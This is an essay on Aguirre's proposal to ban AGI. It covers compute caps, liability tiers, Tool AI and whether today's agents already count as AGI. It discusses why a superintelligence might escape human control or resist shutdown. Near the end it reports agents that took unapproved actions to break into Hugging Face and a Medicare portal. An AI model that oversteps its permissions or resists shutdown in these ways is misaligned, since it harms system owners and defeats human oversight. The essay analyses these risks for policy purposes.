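Aguirre concedes a good deal to those who would permit human-level AI but prohibit superintelligence. He says even autonomous AI at expert level "could be manageable", since society already more or less manages many very clever people with aims of their own. He also says the move from AGI to superintelligence is not inevitable, because developers could still hold back if AGI were fairly centralised and they felt no pressure to race.

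The case against drawing the line just above human level therefore depends mostly on the second step. The evidence for the first step has grown since 2025, given METR's finding that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. But Plan A is meant to remove the pressure in the second step, and someone who thought it would succeed could accept everything else Aguirre says about AGI and still permit AGI. Aguirre thinks preventing further improvement would be nearly impossible once highly autonomous AGI had spread widely.

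For the fourth step, Aguirre asks the reader to imagine a chief executive whose employees all work a hundred times faster than she does. A superintelligence would also be more sophisticated than its supposed commander, and he compares the person in charge to a fern trying to control General Motors. He cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory that roughly requires a controller to have as many knobs and dials as the system has ways to vary.

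The law doesn't prove as much as the fern example suggests. A thermostat controls a room's temperature without tracking the air molecules, because temperature is all it has to control. People might similarly control one thing about a superintelligence, such as whether it keeps running. That would be much harder if the system could plan far better than people can and had goals that a shutdown would frustrate, which is the case Aguirre fears. He says only that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", and he hopes that very different methods might someday produce a general intelligence with provable safety properties.

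He extends the fern story to the AI companies' plan of having each AI align its successor. The fern charms a first-grader, who writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each handover might seem to work, but the company would serve the fern only as far as its executives happened to care about ferns. Under Plan A, human experts could check the first few handovers, but after that the plan would face the same problem.

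### Harm without superintelligence

Aguirre thinks AGI would be dangerous even if it never improved, partly because of its effect on work. He cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators in which wages rise as AI takes over parts of people's jobs, because each worker gets more done, and then collapse once AI can replace the whole worker. On this view, banning AGI would preserve the productivity gains while preventing the collapse in wages.

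Aguirre also argues that people would hand over control voluntarily. If a company's competitors used AGI to make faster and better decisions, its chief executive would have to do the same, and would soon be approving plans she could not understand. Aguirre asks when her role would shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead".

AGI would also concentrate power, because whoever controlled it could replace other people instead of having to persuade or pay them. An obedient AGI would give that power to a company or government. One that refused harmful orders would be safer in that respect, but its owners would not fully control it. Aguirre adds that rival states would see an American or Chinese lead in AGI as a threat to their existence, and that nuclear-armed governments might sabotage the leading project or go to war over it.

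These reasons matter because they do not depend on any forecast of an intelligence explosion. But a ban on AGI would not prevent all the harms they describe. Aguirre accepts that large job losses are probable over several years even if AGI is never built. A company could also dominate an economy with less capable systems.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The 2024 essay mostly avoided the term "AGI" and opposed "superhuman general-purpose AI". In 2025 Aguirre kept the term and gave it a new reading, in which A, G and I stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is AGI if it is strong in all three:

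- Strong autonomy means that the system can do tasks of many steps, or take complex actions in the world, without significant human oversight. It also covers a system that somebody could easily make do so.
- Strong generality means a wide range of uses, including tasks for which nobody specifically trained the system, and a significant ability to learn new ones.
- Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best. A general system has to match them across a broad range.

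Most of his own examples are strong in only one or two of these:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| GPT-4 | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| A self-driving car | Strong | Weak | Depends on how well it drives |

Aguirre's definition has an advantage over the Sanders–Casar one, which compares only the cognitive performance of AI and people. It also separates questions that the word "AGI" often conflates. Helen Toner, who studies AI policy, argues that the term had stopped being useful by 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in a new way but below human level in most respects. An examiner using Aguirre's definition could record both facts.

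Aguirre's prohibition of AGI would still allow some human-level AI. He sets his threshold for intelligence at expert level, while Google DeepMind's definition of AGI only requires a system to match the median person. A general and autonomous assistant about as capable as an ordinary adult would therefore count as AGI under Google DeepMind's definition but be lawful under Aguirre's proposal, which permits general systems "at human but not superhuman level".

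### The four measures

*Keep the Future Human* proposes four measures in its chapter "How to not build AGI". The first is accounting, which would require developers to report the computing power behind every model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations in total or runs at more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, about the speed of 1,000 H100 chips. Developers would begin with quarterly estimates and later attach cryptographic proof to each output.

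The second is a pair of hard caps, initially 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ per second. Chips could help enforce them. A chip can sign messages with a secret key, and since no signal travels faster than light, a signed reply within a thousandth of a second shows that the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. Chips could also be built to connect only to others on an approved list, or to stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their permission. In one version of this, withholding the next permission would switch off a model.

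The third measure is liability, which Aguirre includes partly because it could take effect sooner than regulation. He notes that the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect. He proposes that anyone who built or operated AGI be strictly liable for the harm it caused, as people are for explosives or wild animals, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Each company involved could be liable for the full damages. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, and the worst cases would be crimes.

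Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or provably safe, or that it used less than a tenth of the computing power the caps allow. This gives companies a financial reason to build systems that are weak, narrow or passive. Liability works poorly for the largest disasters, since no company could pay for them and there might be nobody left to sue. Aguirre agrees that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale risks and relies on regulation for those.

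The regulation sorts systems into five tiers. A safety case is a documented argument that a system's risk is acceptably low:

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none of the three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
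| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk, and a kill switch nobody can remove |
| 4 | Also over either cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Only the top tier is prohibited outright, and only until countries agree to raise the cap. A developer could lawfully build AGI by guaranteeing that its risk was bounded. Nobody can do that today, so tier 3 would effectively be a ban for now, but the ban would end automatically if the science improved enough. This requirement is close to the wording that Gary Marcus preferred to the Sanders–Casar bill, and it raises the same problem of who judges the evidence.

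In Aguirre's example of how to begin, the American government would ask companies to stop training runs above the cap and would warn other countries that the runs might resume if they refused to do the same. Registration would come within a year. The United States, China and other chip-making countries would then set up an agency like the one that inspects nuclear material, and chips would eventually report to it directly. He also endorses a stricter proposal, *A Narrow Path*, which would put all frontier development under one international body, but he expects it to need even more political will.

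### What the caps would mean in 2026

When Aguirre proposed the limit of 10²⁷ operations in March 2025, no training run had reached it, but some probably have since. The leading companies do not publish their figures, but if training compute has kept growing about fourfold a year since GPT-4, the largest models reached the limit around January 2026 and are now at three to four times the limit. The tiers forbid release as well as training, so the best models on sale might have to be withdrawn.

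The cap also allows developers to build more capable systems than it did when Aguirre wrote, because algorithms have improved. If they improve threefold a year, 10²⁷ operations now achieve about what 7 × 10²⁷ would have achieved then. Aguirre says that regulators could adjust the caps, and that better algorithms might require a much lower cap or make computing power largely irrelevant. MIRI's draft treaty sets its limit a thousand times lower than Aguirre's.

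His own figures have instead risen. The 2023 essay argued for stopping at about the level of the systems then in use, because nobody knew whether people could control the next generation. One revision gave example caps of 10²⁶ operations for training and 10¹⁶ operations per second for running. The 2025 version raised the training cap tenfold and the running cap ten-thousandfold, and added the liability scheme and the tiers. Each training cap was near or just above the compute used to train the largest models of the time. Setting the cap there makes a ban easier to accept, since nobody has to give anything up, but the same reasoning would produce a still higher cap in December 2026.

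Aguirre estimated that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second to keep pace with human thought. The old running cap would therefore have limited such a model to roughly one to ten times human speed. The new cap would allow 10,000 to 100,000 copies to work together at human speed, which is about the size of the expert groups in Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence.

The other cap prevents most of this because Aguirre's total for any output includes every calculation that could have changed it. That means training the model, training any other AI that supplied its data, and all the work of the copies that contributed. He would therefore add together the work of a thousand agents that read one another's notes, but not separate customers' conversations. This largely settles which copies belong to one system.

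If training used half the allowance of 10²⁷, a group running at full speed would use the other half in 58 days. By then it would have done 1,600 to 16,000 person-years of thinking, far below the 500,000 in Google DeepMind's standard. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the gap would close in about three to five years.

The count stops wherever a person "has provided a significant change to the input". This gives companies a reason to keep people involved, and it is a stricter condition than the human approval in the British bill. But a company could have an engineer rewrite part of its agents' plan every month and argue that this reset the total to zero. An inspector would have to decide whether each change was significant, because no chip can record that.

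### Tool AI

Aguirre calls the permitted alternative Tool AI, meaning AI that people control and use, as opposed to AI that replaces them. It includes narrow systems that outperform any human, general systems that answer questions but do not act, and general assistants below expert level. Tool AI can still be dangerous. Aguirre likens it to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger, and he would put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive.

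Tools can also work together. A general model of modest ability might call on several specialised ones, with ordinary software passing messages between them in language that people can read. The combined system would be broad and highly capable, although no single part would be both. If the system acted by itself, its makers would have to limit what it could do, estimate the probability of failure numerically, and justify the estimate, as aircraft makers do.

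Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof could supply some of these guarantees, such as that a person can always shut a program down. He expected AI to make such proofs practical for much larger programs. AI's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests he was right about its ability to write them. But the hypothesis was already stated precisely, and nobody has stated as precisely what it means for a person to be able to shut down a system that might persuade them not to. The AI that wrote the proof may also exceed his cap.

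*Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, argues that little would be lost by prohibiting general AI. AlphaFold needed about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Physicists need better instruments more than they need replacements, and the economist Michael Webb thought GPT-4-generation models could power 20 or 30 years of growth. Cures for every disease would take longer, which the chapter calls "a real cost", but it argues that people can always build AGI later, once it is safe, and that "almost everyone" will still benefit.

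"Almost everyone" is accurate for a short delay, but on Bostrom's assumptions it isn't for one that lasts decades. Aguirre's answer depends on how much medicine could achieve with AI tools during the delay, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

The chapter's answer to whether people could manage such powerful tools is "a clear…maybe". The tools could help someone make chemical weapons, flood public debate with impersonations, or manipulate people one at a time. The chapter proposes remedies including strict limits on publishing powerful models, public shares in AI companies, and assistants with a legal duty to put the user first.

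### Turning a tool into an agent

A programmer can turn a general model that only answers questions into an agent, if the model is capable enough, without its developer changing anything. The programmer writes a short program, called a scaffold, that gives the model a goal, prompts it for the next step, carries out that step with a web browser or a command line, returns the result to the model and prompts it again.

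Aguirre anticipated this in an earlier essay, which noted that wrappers could turn language models into agents. His definition of autonomy covers any system that someone could easily make autonomous, so a developer could not escape the rules by selling a model without the wrapper. He also wants regulators to assume that users will strip the safeguards from any model they can download.

This closes the loophole, but it might also make the smart, general but passive system that the plan permits almost impossible to sell. People built agents from GPT-4 in 2023, yet Aguirre lists GPT-4 as lacking autonomy, presumably because those agents worked badly. The same scaffold would work much better around a 2026 model. If autonomy depends on how capable the model is, a general model will probably gain it as soon as it reaches expert level. Aguirre partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says it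 may be hard to build a very general and capable intelligence that nobody can easily make autonomous.

He suggests two ways to do it. Developers could train models with little ability to plan ahead, or build "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. A determined user could get around the second restriction by asking an oracle how likely each of a hundred plans is to succeed, then carrying out the best one.

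Other researchers have worked out such designs in more detail. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that forms theories about the world and uses them to give probable answers to questions. It would have no lasting goals and no awareness of its own situation. The paper acknowledges that this system could still become an agent through deliberate modification or by accident. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a predictor that is indifferent to the consequences of its answers and leaves all action to outside software that people can audit. It could use tools only to answer the current question more accurately.

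These designs address the danger that a model will develop its own aims, but they offer much less protection against a user who supplies the aim and writes a scaffold that no one audits. A regulator could require companies to keep such models on their own computers and block long chains of automated requests, but many ordinary business programs send requests this way.

Testing would be difficult too. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues, on evidence it calls preliminary, that a model's answers may not predict how an agent built from it behaves, because the agent receives different inputs, produces different outputs and interacts with its environment differently. If this is right, examiners would have to test each model inside the best available scaffolds and retest it when someone wrote a better one.

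Customers may also be unwilling to settle for tools. Genewein and colleagues expect economic pressure to reduce human oversight, and think the most influential systems will probably be fully autonomous agents even if superhuman performance does not require autonomy. Aguirre replies that this pressure is why a law is needed. Modular, readable systems may cost more to build than one huge network, but the caps and liability rules would make the huge network unavailable or even more expensive. That answer is sound wherever the law applies, but it does not help a country that follows the rules while its rivals run autonomous agents.

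Another problem is that Aguirre's second tier would allow, after an audit, a system that is strong in generality and intelligence and weak only in autonomy. His own account of delegation suggests that such a system could still end up in charge of a great deal. The executive who clicks "yes, go ahead" could be using a passive adviser that never acts. In the 2024 essay, Aguirre wrote that calling this "advice" is disingenuous when the adviser is far more capable than the person and she cannot judge its reasons.

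### Whether today's agents already qualify

Aguirre counts GPT-4 as strongly general and o3, an OpenAI model he had seen by March 2025, as strongly intelligent. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are far more capable than either, and companies sell such models to do long tasks on their own. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out a complicated series of actions that nobody had approved. By these standards, the best agents of late 2026 already combine generality, intelligence and autonomy.

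A defender of the companies would point to the requirement that a general system match experts across a broad range of tasks. None of the models met Epoch AI's standard on any of Epoch's own work. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, defines AGI as AI more capable than skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, and concludes that it has not arrived. He adds that AI with a narrower range than people's will remain a tool. The incidents of 2026 count against this claim, because the agent that breached the Medicare portal had a narrower range than a person and did not behave like a tool.

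If regulators decided that current agents qualify, their developers would need a safety case guaranteeing bounded risk. Judging by METR's review, Anthropic could hardly provide one. A proposal meant to stop development before AGI would then require governments to withdraw products from sale, and Aguirre warns that this is exceedingly difficult once a system has spread.

### How visible this line is

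Aguirre's boundary is a matter of degree. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) grades systems' agency along eight dimensions, and a court would have to choose a cutoff on each. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) proposes a simpler rule that would prohibit only the highest level of autonomy and require people to keep some control over any AGI. An inspector could apply this rule without measuring intelligence, but it would permit a superhuman system whose owner occasionally approved its plans.

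In some ways the combination of three properties is still easier to recognise than superintelligence. Examiners can compare a system with human experts, but nobody can assemble 50,000 experts for ten years to see whether an AI beats them. Autonomy leaves records, such as how long an agent worked and which actions a person approved. Examiners can also practise on systems already on sale.

Mistakes would also do less harm at Aguirre's line than at one just below superintelligence. An examiner who wrongly passed a system slightly over Aguirre's line would have allowed one more expert-level agent, which Aguirre thinks might be manageable, and could correct the error if nobody had yet used the agent to build something better. The same mistake at the higher line would be much harder to correct.
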